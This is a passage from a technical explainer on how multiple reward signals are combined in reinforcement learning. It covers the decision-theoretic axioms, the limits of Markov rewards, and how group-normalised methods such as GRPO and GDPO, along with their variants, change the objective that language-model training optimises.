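Ranking policies by how many signals reach a set threshold also breaks continuity. Skalse and Abate (2024) consider this kind of goal in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. Suppose there are two signals and each should have an expected total of at least 0.5. Then (1, 1) reaches both targets, (1, 0) reaches one and (0, 0) reaches neither. Continuity requires some mix of (1, 1) and (0, 0) to be exactly as good as (1, 0), but every such mix has the same total on both signals, so it reaches both targets or neither.

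Independence fails too. The options (1, 1) and (0.6, 0.6) tie, since each reaches both targets. Mixing each evenly with (0, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5), which still reaches both, and (0.3, 0.3), which reaches neither.

### The lowest signal

The max-min rule scores a policy by its lowest expected signal, which protects against doing very badly on any one signal. Suppose a car company measures progress and comfort on a common scale and has three driving policies: Quick at (4, 1), Balanced at (2, 2) and Gentle at (0, 4). Their scores are 1, 2 and 0, so Balanced beats Quick.

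Mixing Quick evenly with Gentle gives (2, 2.5), for a score of 2. Mixing Balanced evenly with Gentle gives (1, 3), for a score of 1. The order has reversed, so independence fails. This happens because Gentle adds the comfort that Quick lacks but lowers Balanced's progress.

The other three axioms hold. The rule gives every policy a number, so its ranking is complete and transitive. Continuity holds because that number changes without jumps as the probabilities change, so a mix that goes from worse than some option to better than it must tie with it at some point in between.

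As with the product of the taxi's rides, the failure depends on averaging before combining the totals. If the company instead takes the lower of the two totals on each trajectory and then averages, all four axioms hold. If each policy always produces the same trajectory, the mix of Quick and Gentle would score 0.5 and the mix of Balanced and Gentle would score 1, so the mixes would rank in the same order as Quick and Balanced themselves.

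*Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) lists max-min alongside the weighted sum as a way to combine several scores into a single reward for a training algorithm. Using max-min this way, on the scores of each finished response, satisfies the axioms.

*Risk Aware and Multi-Objective Decision Making with Distributional Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) reports that research on agents with several signals more often puts the function outside the expectation, while game theory more often puts it inside. Weng (2017) argues in *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making* that a non-linear function generally makes sense only on expected totals, because designers normally have those totals in mind when they choose it. If so, the usual placement in research on these agents breaks independence.

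Some designers prefer a smoothed minimum, which gives most of the weight to the lowest signal and a little to the others. This makes the agent less conservative, but a lightly smoothed minimum still reverses the order of Quick and Balanced in the same way.

### Strict priorities

Under a lexicographic preference, a lower-priority signal counts only when all the higher ones tie. Suppose the van company drops its budget and puts cost strictly first, with reward second. Slow and Stop both cost 0, so the company ranks them by reward. Slow comes first, then Stop, then Fast.

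Under strict priority, any mix of Slow and Fast that includes some chance of Fast, even one in a billion, has a positive expected cost and so loses to Stop. Slow on its own beats Stop. No mix is exactly as good as Stop, so continuity fails. With a finite penalty, however large, some mix always ties with Stop. For example, if each unit of cost subtracts 1,000 points, Fast scores −990, and the tie occurs when the chance of Fast is 1 in 991.

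Ranking options by the first signal on which they differ still satisfies independence. Mixing two options with the same third one, in the same proportion, shrinks the gap between them by the same factor on every signal, so the first signal on which they differ and the direction of that difference stay the same. In the van example, an even mix of Slow and Stop has an expected penalty of 0 and an even mix of Fast and Stop has one of 0.5, so the mix with Slow ranks higher, just as Slow ranks above Fast.

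Shakerinava and colleagues build on a general theorem from 1954 by Melvin Hausner, who dropped continuity but kept completeness, transitivity and independence. An agent whose preferences satisfy these three axioms ranks lotteries by a list of expected utilities, compared in order of priority. Ordinary expected utility is the case where the list has one entry.

Hausner's theorem doesn't give the length of the list. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two entries are enough when one kind of outcome is infinitely bad and continuity holds among the others. The first entry ranks lotteries by the probability of avoiding that outcome, and the second breaks ties by expected utility. In their example, an agent has four steps to take on a map where some squares carry a 10% chance of disaster. From one square, the agent gives up a high reward on the right because the left is safer. From another, both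 directions are equally dangerous, so it goes right, where expected utility is higher.

An infinite penalty is a cruder way to put safety first than a lexicographic preference. As in the earlier crash example, every policy with any chance of a crash gets an expected reward of minus infinity, which breaks independence as well as continuity. A policy with a 1% chance of a crash therefore ties with one that has a 50% chance, whereas a lexicographic preference ranks the safer policy higher.

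A budget of zero is closer to strict priority. In the van example, it allows only Slow and Stop. If the company also uses reward to separate options that are equally far over the budget, the constrained and lexicographic rankings become identical. Shakerinava and colleagues compare the methods on a route past a dangerous area. Strict priority and a risk limit of zero both send the agent around the area, while a penalty or a looser limit can send it through one corner to save distance.

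Under strict priority, the second signal rarely matters, because it only breaks ties in the first, and estimates from real driving almost never tie exactly. A policy with a crash probability of 0.00200 ranks above one with 0.00201 even if it takes ten times as long. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic goals suit only cases in which no trade-off is acceptable, and that such cases may be uncommon in practice.

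### Majority votes

People who disagree about weights might still agree to count how many signals favour each option. Suppose there are three options and three signals.

| Option | Signal 1 | Signal 2 | Signal 3 | Sum with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

A majority vote across signals can break transitivity. For example, if A beats B on signals 1 and 2, B beats C on signals 1 and 3, and C beats A on signals 2 and 3, each vote is two to one and the preferences form a cycle. If each winner is ahead by 1 on two signals and behind by 2 on the third, a weighted sum with equal weights ties all three options, because it includes the margins that the vote ignores.

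Condorcet described such cycles among voters in 1785. May (1954) argued in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, from experiments and theory, that many people's economic preferences lack the transitivity that a utility function needs.

Cycles also occur in real measurements. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) examined a benchmark that tests language models on exam questions in 57 subjects and records several metrics for each. The table shows the results of three older models on formal logic. Higher values are better for accuracy, and lower values are better for the other two metrics.

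| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length, so the three comparisons form a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues searched sets of three metrics for such cycles and found them in 51 of the 57 subjects.

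Averaging each model's rank across the metrics avoids cycles, but the order of two models can depend on a third. On high-school world history, Claude-3-Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 among 15 models. GPT-3.5 moved ahead when Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15, was added. Llama-2 was faster than Claude-3-Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so of the two, only Claude-3-Opus dropped in rank on time. Gordienko and colleagues found reversals like this in 44 subjects.

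The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that some such defect is unavoidable. With three or more options, no method of merging rankings can meet all these conditions for every possible set of rankings:

- The overall ranking is complete and transitive.
- If every signal ranks one option above another, so does the overall ranking.
- No single signal always decides the result.
- The order of two options depends only on how each signal ranks those two.

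The last condition is called "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but it differs from the vNM independence axiom. It concerns adding options to a list, whereas the vNM axiom concerns mixing options into lotteries. Arrow's theorem does not apply to weighted sums because they use the sizes of the signals as well as their rankings.

Gordienko and colleagues show that a majority ranking is transitive, and so has no cycles, if the models can be arranged on a line where each metric has a single peak and ranks models lower the further they are from it. Every subject met this condition in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics tested.

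The same problem arises when a company trains a reward function on many people's pooled judgements, because no set of scores, one per response, can fit a majority cycle, as *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) points out.

A vote over expected signals satisfies independence, because mixing in a common third option never changes which of two options is ahead on a signal. But it can break continuity. The option (1, 1, 0) beats (0, 0, 1) by two votes to one, and (0, 0, 1) beats (−1, −1, 0) by three to none. A mix of (1, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 0) beats (0, 0, 1) if (1, 1, 0) has a probability above one half and loses otherwise, so no mix of the two ties with (0, 0, 1).

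Even a single signal can produce a cycle if the designer prefers whichever of two policies is more likely to get the higher return. Weng describes this rule, probabilistic dominance, as the usual one in research on agents that learn from comparisons instead of numerical rewards. Suppose policy A's return is 2, 4 or 9, B's is 1, 6 or 8, and C's is 3, 5 or 7, each with probability 1/3. In independent runs, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. All three have an expected return of 5, so an agent that maximises expected return is indifferent between them.

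Weng suggests using probabilistic dominance in contests, or when an agent faces a decision only a few times and an average is a poor guide to the likely result. Weng lists three remedies for cycles: assuming conditions that rule them out, replacing the rule with a stricter one from voting theory, and allowing random choices among policies. Random choices help because there is always a best way to randomize, even when no single policy beats all the others.

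### Signals without agreed weights

A designer with several signals and no weights can still rank some policies. Under a rule known as Pareto dominance, one policy is at least as good as another if it is at least as good on every signal. This rule violates completeness because it leaves some pairs unranked, such as Quick at (4, 1), which is ahead on progress, and Gentle at (0, 4), which is ahead on comfort.

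The missing judgement between Quick and Gentle differs from a tie. Suppose engineers improve Quick on both signals, to (5, 2). If Quick and Gentle had been equally good, the improved version would have to beat Gentle. But Pareto dominance still does not rank the improved version against Gentle.

Treating incomparable options as tied would restore completeness but break transitivity. Quick would tie with Gentle, and Gentle would tie with the improved Quick, so transitivity would require the original Quick to be at least as good as the improved one, which is false. Weng mentions that one way of comparing policies by Pareto dominance treats incomparable trajectories as equivalent, and calls this a minor issue, but it matters for the axioms because the resulting ranking is not transitive.

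Knowing the weights roughly may not be enough to choose an action. At the amber light in the earlier example, the car should stop under the fixed driving reward but drive on under the aggressive one. A designer who knows only that the right weights lie between those of the two rewards can't say what the car should do.

The version of continuity that requires some mix of the best and worst options to tie with the middle one also fails. The option (2, 2) dominates (1, 0), which dominates (0, 0). Every mix of (2, 2) and (0, 0) has equal totals on the two signals, so none of them ties with (1, 0).

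Bowling and colleagues compare the lack of a judgement to the philosophical problem of weighing justice against mercy, and note that Robert Aumann developed a version of utility theory without the completeness axiom in 1962. But an agent still has to act, so somebody has to choose among the policies that no other policy dominates. According to Weng, the number of such policies can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

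### When can a single Markov reward express the goal?

Skalse and Abate asked which goals involving several signals can be expressed with a single Markov reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. They define a goal as any rule that ranks all policies using only the expected total of each signal. A Markov reward expresses the goal if it ranks all policies the same way the goal does, with the environment and discount factor unchanged.

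The main theorem is that if any Markov reward expresses a goal, then some fixed weighted sum of the signals also expresses it. An engineer who has shown that no fixed weighted sum expresses a goal therefore doesn't need to look for another Markov reward that does.

Two comparisons are enough to rule out all weights for the van's budget. With weight w1 on reward and w2 on cost, Slow beats Fast only if w1 > 10·w1 + w2, which means w2 < −9·w1. The even mix of Fast and Stop beats the even mix of Slow and Stop only if 5·w1 + 0.5·w2 > 0.5·w1, which means w2 > −9·w1 and contradicts the first condition.

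The theorem resembles Harsanyi's, but Skalse and Abate couldn't simply apply his. They describe Harsanyi's theorem as assuming finitely many outcomes and using ties between all possible lotteries. In reinforcement learning there may be infinitely many trajectories, and policies produce only some of the lotteries over them. Their proof has four steps:

1. Describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, counting later visits for less because of discounting. The expected return is then the sum of these visit counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action.
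2. If two policies have the same expected total on every signal, the goal ranks them equally. A reward that expresses the goal must therefore give them the same expected return.
3. By changing the policy slightly, an engineer can shift the visit counts in any direction that the environment permits. So any shift that leaves every signal's total unchanged must also leave the expected return unchanged.
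4. By linear algebra, a linear quantity that stays fixed whenever several others stay fixed is a weighted sum of those others, plus a constant.

Skalse and Abate then apply the theorem to four goals. In each case, a single Markov reward works only in degenerate situations:

- **Strict priorities.** Every signal that affects the ranking of policies must rank them in the same order as the top one or in exactly the opposite order. The lower signals then never break a tie.
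- **Max-min.** One signal must be the lowest, or tied for lowest, under every policy.
- **Number of targets reached.** For each target, either every policy reaches it or none does.
- **A budget or threshold.** Either every policy meets it, no policy meets it, or the constrained signal and the main signal rank all policies identically.

In these situations the rule involves no real trade-off. For example, a cost budget makes no difference on a route where even the highest-cost policy stays within it. But the ranking still breaks continuity when the lowest-cost policies only just meet the budget. With a budget of zero, for instance, the van company still uses reward to rank Slow above Stop.

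The theorem concerns the ranking of all policies, but an engineer may care only about the best one. Skalse and Abate show that a Markov reward can make any fixed, non-random policy optimal by giving 0 for the actions that the policy takes and −1 for all others. Under strict priorities, for example, the van's best option is Slow, which is easy to reward. Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter test of ranking all policies correctly, because training rarely finds the exact optimum in a complex environment and the reward must therefore rank imperfect policies too.

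Writing such a reward also requires knowing the best policy in advance. Shakerinava and colleagues still accept that a simple scalar reward may be enough for a particular task when the environment is known and fixed.

Some goals fail even the weaker test. Skalse and Abate give the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. No Markov reward makes this the only optimal policy, because if the random mix is optimal, always playing rock is optimal too. The van's even mix of Slow and Fast has the same problem.

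Like the taxi's product of rides, some attitudes to risk satisfy the four vNM axioms but break the fifth, which Markov rewards need. For example, a designer might prefer a certain return of 5 to a 50% chance of 11 and a 50% chance of 0. Maximizing the expected square root of the return gives this preference, since √5 is about 2.24 and half of √11 is about 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is at least 0.5, no Markov reward has returns that equal the square roots of a non-trivial Markov reward's returns on every conceivable trajectory.

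Some instructions are about what an agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". An ordinary reward can express this in any one environment, for example by penalising every state from which the agent can't get back to the start. But those states differ between environments, so an engineer has to write a new reward for each one.

Shuwa Miura showed in 2022 that rewards made of several numbers can express more goals than single numbers can. Bowling and colleagues reply that the extra goals always break at least one axiom. The table gives a small counterexample for each rule. Signals appear in the order listed, and higher values are better except for cost.

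| Combination rule | Axiom broken | Smallest counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Budget on expected cost | Independence | With (reward, cost) and a budget of 0.5, Slow (1, 0) beats Fast (10, 1), but an even mix of Fast and Stop (0, 0) beats an even mix of Slow and Stop |
| Budget on expected cost | Continuity | No mix of Slow and Fast ties with Stop |
| Number of targets reached | Independence | With targets of 0.5, (1, 1) ties with (0.6, 0.6), but not after an even mix of each with (0, 0) |
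| Number of targets reached | Continuity | With targets of 0.5, no mix of (1, 1) and (0, 0) ties with (1, 0) |
| Lowest expected signal | Independence | (2, 2) beats (4, 1), but loses after an even mix of each with (0, 4) |
| Strict priority for low cost | Continuity | Slow beats Stop, but any mix of Slow with some chance of Fast loses to Stop |
| Infinite penalty for a crash | Independence and continuity | Crossing safely beats stopping, but they tie if each carries the same small chance of a crash, and no mix of crossing safely and crashing ties with stopping |
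| Majority of signals | Transitivity | (3, 2, 1) beats (2, 1, 3), which beats (1, 3, 2), which beats (3, 2, 1) |
| Higher chance of a better return | Transitivity | Equal chances of 2, 4 or 9 beat 1, 6 or 8, which beat 3, 5 or 7, which beat 2, 4 or 9 |
| Signals with no agreed weights | Completeness | (4, 1) and (0, 4) have no order |

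## What happens when the weights or scales change during training?

Weights can change without violating the axioms as long as each trajectory still gets one fixed number. A weight may therefore depend on the state or on the agent's own actions, but not on which alternatives are being compared. Several popular methods for training language models rescale each signal according to the other answers in a sampled group, so which of two answers ranks higher can depend on a third.

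### Which changing weights are harmless?

Suppose a taxi gives comfort a weight of 2 when it carries a passenger and 0 when it is empty. Whether a passenger is aboard is part of the state s, so the reward at each step is

r = w1(s)·r1 + w2(s)·r2 + ... + wk(s)·rk

which is an ordinary Markov reward. The earlier proof applies unchanged. If a weight depends on the time of day, the designer can add a clock to the state.

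A weight can also depend on a language model's answer. Liu and colleagues gave the length signal a weight of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. This raised one model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of over-long answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Each answer still has a single score that doesn't depend on the other answers.

If a designer schedules the weight on length to drop from 1 to 0.25 halfway through training, each half has an objective that satisfies the axioms, but the two objectives differ. Some methods change the weights continually, for example by adjusting a Lagrange multiplier to enforce a budget. *SAW* (2026) changes them according to the stage of training, because correctness often stops improving while format is still changing.

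Changing the weights or scales during training can make updates too large, too small or too noisy, while training still moves toward the policies with the highest weighted sum. It can also change the objective, so that the average update increases something other than the weighted sum, which more data doesn't fix.

### How GRPO works

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is a common way to train language models. For each question, it does the following:

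1. Sample a group of K answers from the current policy.
2. Score each answer on every signal and add the weighted scores to get a total R.
3. Subtract the group's mean total from each answer's total.
4. Divide the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the totals are.

The result is the answer's advantage:

A = (R − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R).

Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Suppose a model gets one point for a correct answer and one for staying within the length limit, and four answers have totals of 2, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.82, so the advantages are 1.22, 0, 0 and −1.22.

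Subtracting the mean makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction, as long as each answer's reward depends only on that answer. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps the order of the answers within a group but changes how much each question affects the updates.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, worked out the effect for rewards that are simply right or wrong. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)), which is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and about 0.1 at p = 0.01. An extra point of success therefore counts about five times as much on the harder question. With large groups, GRPO approximately maximises the average over questions of

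h(p) = (2/π)·arcsin √p

instead of the average of p. Both p and h(p) run from 0 to 1.

This changes the objective, and the new objective violates independence. Suppose two questions are equally common, and policy A answers them correctly 100% and 50% of the time, while policy B answers each correctly 80% of the time. B has the higher average success (80% against 75%), but A has the higher average h (0.75 against 0.70). Now mix each policy evenly with policy C, which succeeds 0% and 50% of the time. The mixture with A succeeds 50% of the time on both questions and has an average h of 0.50. The mixture with B succeeds 40% and 65% of the time and has an average h of 0.52, so the order reverses. This happens because a non-linear function is applied outside the expectation, as with the product of the taxi's expected rides.

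Davis and Recht point out that the best policy doesn't change if the model is flexible enough to answer every question correctly, because h is highest at p = 1. The difference matters when the model can improve on some questions only by getting worse at others.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also change the best policy on a single question. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict probabilities, such as the probability that disabling a gene will strongly affect a cell. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. On average, this reward is highest when the model reports the true probability.

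All the predictions in a group are scored against the same outcome. If most of them are above 50%, their rewards are more spread out when the event doesn't happen than when it does. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore shrinks the penalty for overconfidence. In a simulation with 20 kinds of event, GRPO pushed every prediction to 1% or 99%, the most extreme values available. In the gene experiment, the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it.

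### GDPO normalises each signal separately

Liu and colleagues were concerned about a different effect of the division. Suppose the model gives two answers, each scored on two signals worth 0 or 1. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. The update is the same size even though the better answer succeeds on one signal in the first case and on both in the second.

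Their alternative is group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO), which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation for each signal before adding:

A = w1·(r1 − mean of r1)/(standard deviation of r1) + ... + wk·(rk − mean of rk)/(standard deviation of rk).

It then rescales the results across the whole batch of questions, so that adding more signals doesn't make the updates larger. In the two-answer example, before this rescaling, totals of 0 and 1 still give advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, but totals of 0 and 2 now give −1.41 and 1.41.

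The table shows some of the results. The tool-calling test measures whether a model calls the right software functions with the right inputs, and the other two are mathematics benchmarks.

| Test and model size | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Other signal, GRPO | Other signal, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, 1.5 billion parameters | 30.2% | 32.8% | 76.3% in correct format | 80.7% in correct format |
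| AIME, 1.5 billion parameters | 23.1% | 29.4% | 10.8% over-long | 6.5% over-long |
| OlympiadBench, 7 billion parameters | 60.2% | 59.7% | 1.1% over-long | 0.4% over-long |

In the first two rows, GDPO is better on both signals, so it has the higher weighted sum under any positive weights. In the last row, it is 0.5 points worse than GRPO on accuracy and 0.7 better on length, so GDPO is slightly ahead under equal weights, but GRPO is ahead if accuracy is weighted more than 1.4 times as much as length.

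In *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026) later also found that GDPO outperformed GRPO. On a newer version of the tool-calling test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 48.5% accuracy with GRPO and 50.4% with GDPO, and correct formatting rose from 81.0% to 97.1%. *Two is better than one* (2026) gives a reason why normalising each signal separately can help. If the signals are added first, the one that varies most dominates the total. In Liu and colleagues' tool-calling experiment, the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1.

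Removing the division altogether had mixed results. *Learning When to Think* (2026) removed it because dividing magnifies tiny differences. Two correct answers with rewards of 1 and 0.999 get advantages of 0.71 and −0.71, the same as a correct and a wrong answer would get. But when Liu and colleagues removed the division in the tool-calling task, the model never learned the format and scored 0% on it.

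GDPO doesn't always work well either. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports four runs with variants of GDPO, none of which beat the existing baseline. The log attributes two of the failures to dilution of the correctness signal. Another run ran out of memory, so the four failures are weaker evidence against GDPO than they might seem.

Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRLa*, applied GDPO to image captioning with signals for accuracy, coverage and language quality. They prove that if the rest of the group stays the same, an answer's advantage under GRPO depends only on the total of its signals, and that this isn't true of GDPO. A designer who wants to maximise a weighted sum should want GRPO's property, since two answers with the same total are equally good. Ye, Saveris and colleagues instead present it as a defect, because it hides differences between answers.

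### A third answer can reverse the order of two others

Suppose answer X scores (1, 0) on two equally weighted signals and answer Y scores (0, 1), so both total 1. A third answer, scoring (10, 0), is then added to the group.

On the first signal the scores are 1, 0 and 10, with a mean of 3.67 and a standard deviation of 5.51. X gets (1 − 3.67)/5.51 = −0.48 and Y gets −0.67. On the second signal the scores are 0, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.58. X gets −0.58 and Y gets 1.15. Adding the two normalized scores gives −1.06 for X and 0.49 for Y.

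| Answers in the group | X under GRPO | Y under GRPO | X under GDPO | Y under GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X, Y and (10, 0) | −0.58 | −0.58 | −1.06 | 0.49 |
| X, Y and (0, 10) | −0.58 | −0.58 | 0.49 | −1.06 |

GDPO ranks Y above X when the third answer is (10, 0), but X above Y when it is (0, 10). Its final rescaling across the batch treats all the answers alike, so it doesn't change their order. No fixed reward can give both results, because no utility function can rank each answer above the other. GRPO ties X and Y in every group.

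A similar reversal occurred when Llama-2 was added to a ranking of language models by average rank, and both reversals violate the same condition of Arrow's theorem. In training, one group makes Y more likely and the other makes X more likely, and if the preference keeps reversing, the policy can oscillate.

*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) derives GDPO's effective weights. If the standard deviations are held constant, GDPO's average update on each question increases a weighted sum in which signal k has weight wk divided by that signal's standard deviation. In the group with (10, 0), a point on the second signal counts about 9.5 times (5.51/0.58) as much as a point on the first. Adding the signals before normalising keeps the weights in the designer's chosen proportions.

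If these weights depended only on the question, they would be harmless, because the question is part of the state. But the standard deviations also depend on the current policy's answers, so the weights change as the policy learns, which changes the objective. If the signals are 0 or 1, we can apply Davis and Recht's formula to each signal separately, which shows that with large groups GDPO maximises a weighted sum of h(p) over the signals. The reversal with policies A, B and C therefore also occurs on a single question if the two percentages are the success rates on two equally weighted signals.

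The size of the effect depends on the signals and the group size. Olaleye and colleagues note that with 0-or-1 signals and groups of four, the standard deviation is always 0.50 or 0.58 unless all the scores are equal, so the weights barely change. With groups of 16, it ranges from 0.25 to 0.52, so one signal can count up to twice as much as another with the same nominal weight. Signals with no fixed range can produce much larger distortions.

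A newer method from Zheng and colleagues adds a further adjustment by giving more weight to signals that vary within few groups. A signal contributes nothing in a group where every answer gets the same score, so these signals would otherwise have less influence over the whole batch. For example, a signal that varies in 20% of groups gets twice the weight of one that varies in 80%, before any cap. This sped up training in tool calling, where the format score reached 0.8 in 14 or 15 steps, compared with 19 for GDPO and 34 for GRPO. But the weights now depend on the whole batch, so the objective still changes during training.

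A weighted sum of correlated signals counts their shared variation more than once. Olaleye and colleagues tried to correct for this, but their correction can make a weight negative. With chosen weights of 1 and 0.3, the smaller one becomes negative when the correlation exceeds 0.55. In a mathematics experiment, the correctness and format signals had a correlation of about 0.98, and the weights on the normalised signals became 2.94 for correctness and −2.01 for format. Although the designer had given format a positive weight, the average format score fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training. In a tool-calling experiment with three signals, the method gave 3.8% more reward than GDPO during training but slightly lower accuracy on new problems.

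### CorrGRPO keeps the total and changes the divisor

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for correlations, but without changing the total. It subtracts the group's mean total, as GRPO does, then divides by the square root of the sum of all entries in the signals' correlation matrix. For two signals with correlation ρ, the divisor is √(2 + 2ρ), which is 1.41 when the signals are uncorrelated, 2 when they always rise together, and 1 when ρ is −0.5. For the same differences in total, updates are therefore larger when the signals conflict.

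GRPO's divisor depends on the signals' scales as well as their correlations. In Hu and colleagues' example with three signals, one large-scale signal accounts for 91% of the variance that determines the divisor, even though the other two are almost perfectly correlated. Under CorrGRPO that correlation has much more influence.

X and Y have the same total, so they tie under CorrGRPO whatever the third answer is. Hu and colleagues prove that, for any one group, CorrGRPO's update points in the same direction as GRPO's and differs only in size. The scaling factor varies between groups, so CorrGRPO can still change how much one question counts relative to another. The proof doesn't establish which policy training settles on when questions compete.

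The experiments cover three kinds of task:

- **Code generation.** The reward is a weighted sum of seven signals, including whether the program runs, passes its tests and runs quickly. A 7-billion-parameter model solved an average of 51.5% of problems across four benchmarks, against 48.9% with GDPO and 47.3% with GRPO. A 1.5-billion-parameter model also improved on average, but on one set of competition problems it fell from 13.1% with GRPO to 10.3%.
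- **Tool calling.** A 7-billion-parameter model got every part of the call right on 67.6% of test problems, against 63.4% with GRPO. With a test set of only 80, that is a difference of about three problems.
- **Security.** The model earns one point for completing the user's task and one for ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads. A combined score for usefulness and security rose from 31.4% to 47.9% for a 7-billion-parameter model on one benchmark. On another, an 8-billion-parameter model slipped from 80.3% to 79.6%.

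### When the reward itself depends on the group

Some designers encourage varied answers by rewarding each answer for being different from the others in its group. Subtracting the group's mean reward is then no longer harmless, because each answer affects the rewards of the others.

To maximise the group's average reward, an update should credit each answer with its own reward plus its full effect on the other answers' rewards. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that GRPO without the division multiplies that effect by −1/(K − 1) instead of +1, where K is the number of answers in the group. An answer that raises the others' rewards also raises the mean that GRPO subtracts, so GRPO penalises it. Gao and colleagues compare this to a tournament in which each answer gains by beating the rest of its group.

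Suppose two answers each have a quality of 0.8, and the reward is 0.8 × (1 + 2d), where d is 1 if the answers are different and 0 if they are the same. Two different answers earn 2.4 each, and two identical answers earn 0.8 each. In both cases, each reward equals the group mean, so both advantages are 0 and GRPO does nothing to encourage variety. If the reward instead includes a separate bonus for the distance between answers, GRPO always gives that bonus less than half of its proper weight. The share is zero in groups of two, a third in groups of four and three sevenths in groups of eight.

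Gao and colleagues' correction, Team-GRPO, credits each answer according to how much the group's average reward would change without it. They tested GRPO and Team-GRPO on survey questions from many countries. The model answered as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, and its answers were supposed to match that country's spread of opinion. The untrained model had a squared error of 0.20. With two answers per question, GRPO raised the error to 0.49 because the model gave the majority answer almost every time, while Team-GRPO lowered it to 0.08. Larger groups reduced GRPO's error only to 0.18.

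On a test of open-ended questions, the untrained model gave 4.33 distinct answers in ten attempts. After training with groups of two, the GRPO model gave 2.65 and the Team-GRPO model gave 4.56. Single answers from the GRPO model scored higher for quality (9.04 against 8.51), so someone who needs only one answer might prefer it.

Gao and colleagues give stronger evidence than the other papers here that the objective changes. They prove it, and 12 training runs of a 9-billion-parameter model ended very close to the policies they had calculated in advance. They also prove that for some rewards, such as quality multiplied by distance in groups of more than two, GRPO's average update doesn't climb any objective, so there is no ranking of policies for the axioms to apply to.

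Team-GRPO satisfies the axioms if the outcome is the whole group of answers, because each group then has one fixed reward. In the same way, the taxi company's outcome was the whole run of 1,000 shifts. The axioms fail if the outcome is a single answer, because a designer who wants 60% of answers to be "yes" and 40% "no" strictly prefers that mixture to always answering "yes" or always answering "no", and no utility function over single answers allows that preference.

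### Combining policies instead of rewards

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRISM, which trains a separate "positive" policy for each signal instead of adding the signals during training. It also trains one "negative" policy to produce answers that fail on at least one signal. All the policies share one neural network. To choose the next token, PRISM takes a weighted sum of the positive policies' token scores and subtracts a multiple of the negative policy's scores. A designer can change these weights after training.

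In theory, the combined policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of the signals, minus one penalty for failing any of them and another for moving away from the starting model. The weighted sum and the first penalty give each answer a single number, so they satisfy the axioms. The second penalty doesn't fit this form, because it depends on the probabilities of all the answers and can favour random choice.

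In practice, PRISM trains each policy on signals normalised within the group. A third answer can therefore still change how strongly training separates X from Y on one signal, as in GDPO. Liang and colleagues mainly want to stop conflicting signals from interfering in the same update and distorting the step. Their experiments test whether this improves performance, but don't establish which objective the practical method maximises.

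On two sets of science questions, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 62.7 overall with PRISM and 45.0 with GDPO. Most of the gain came from formatting. On the harder set, correct formatting rose from 26.3% to 81.3%, while accuracy rose only from 28.4% to 33.0%. Liang and colleagues report a lead of 8.0 points for a Qwen model of the same size, but one of the averages used to calculate it doesn't match its component scores. Recalculating from those scores gives a lead of about 2.6 points. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the lead over the best alternative was 0.6 points. Memory and computation grow with the number of policies, and a system with seven signals would run eight policies for every token.

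## What if the signals are discounted at different rates?

An agent whose signals have different discount factors can make a plan and then drop it, even if the weights never change and nothing unexpected happens. The weighted total gives each trajectory one number, so the agent's ranking at the start satisfies the four vNM axioms, and so does its new ranking if it recalculates a step later. But the two rankings can disagree, because a signal with a low discount factor counts for much more when it is close in time. Ruling this out requires a fifth axiom, which a sum with fixed weights generally violates when the discount factors differ.

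### What the four axioms leave out

The taxi's step-by-step rewards were differences in the utility u of its running totals. Bowling and colleagues point out that the same method works for any utility over whole trajectories. If h is the history so far and x is the next step (what the agent observes and what it does), the reward for x is

u(h followed by x) − u(h).

However, this reward may depend on everything that came before, so calculating it can require remembering the whole run, whereas the taxi needed only two running totals.

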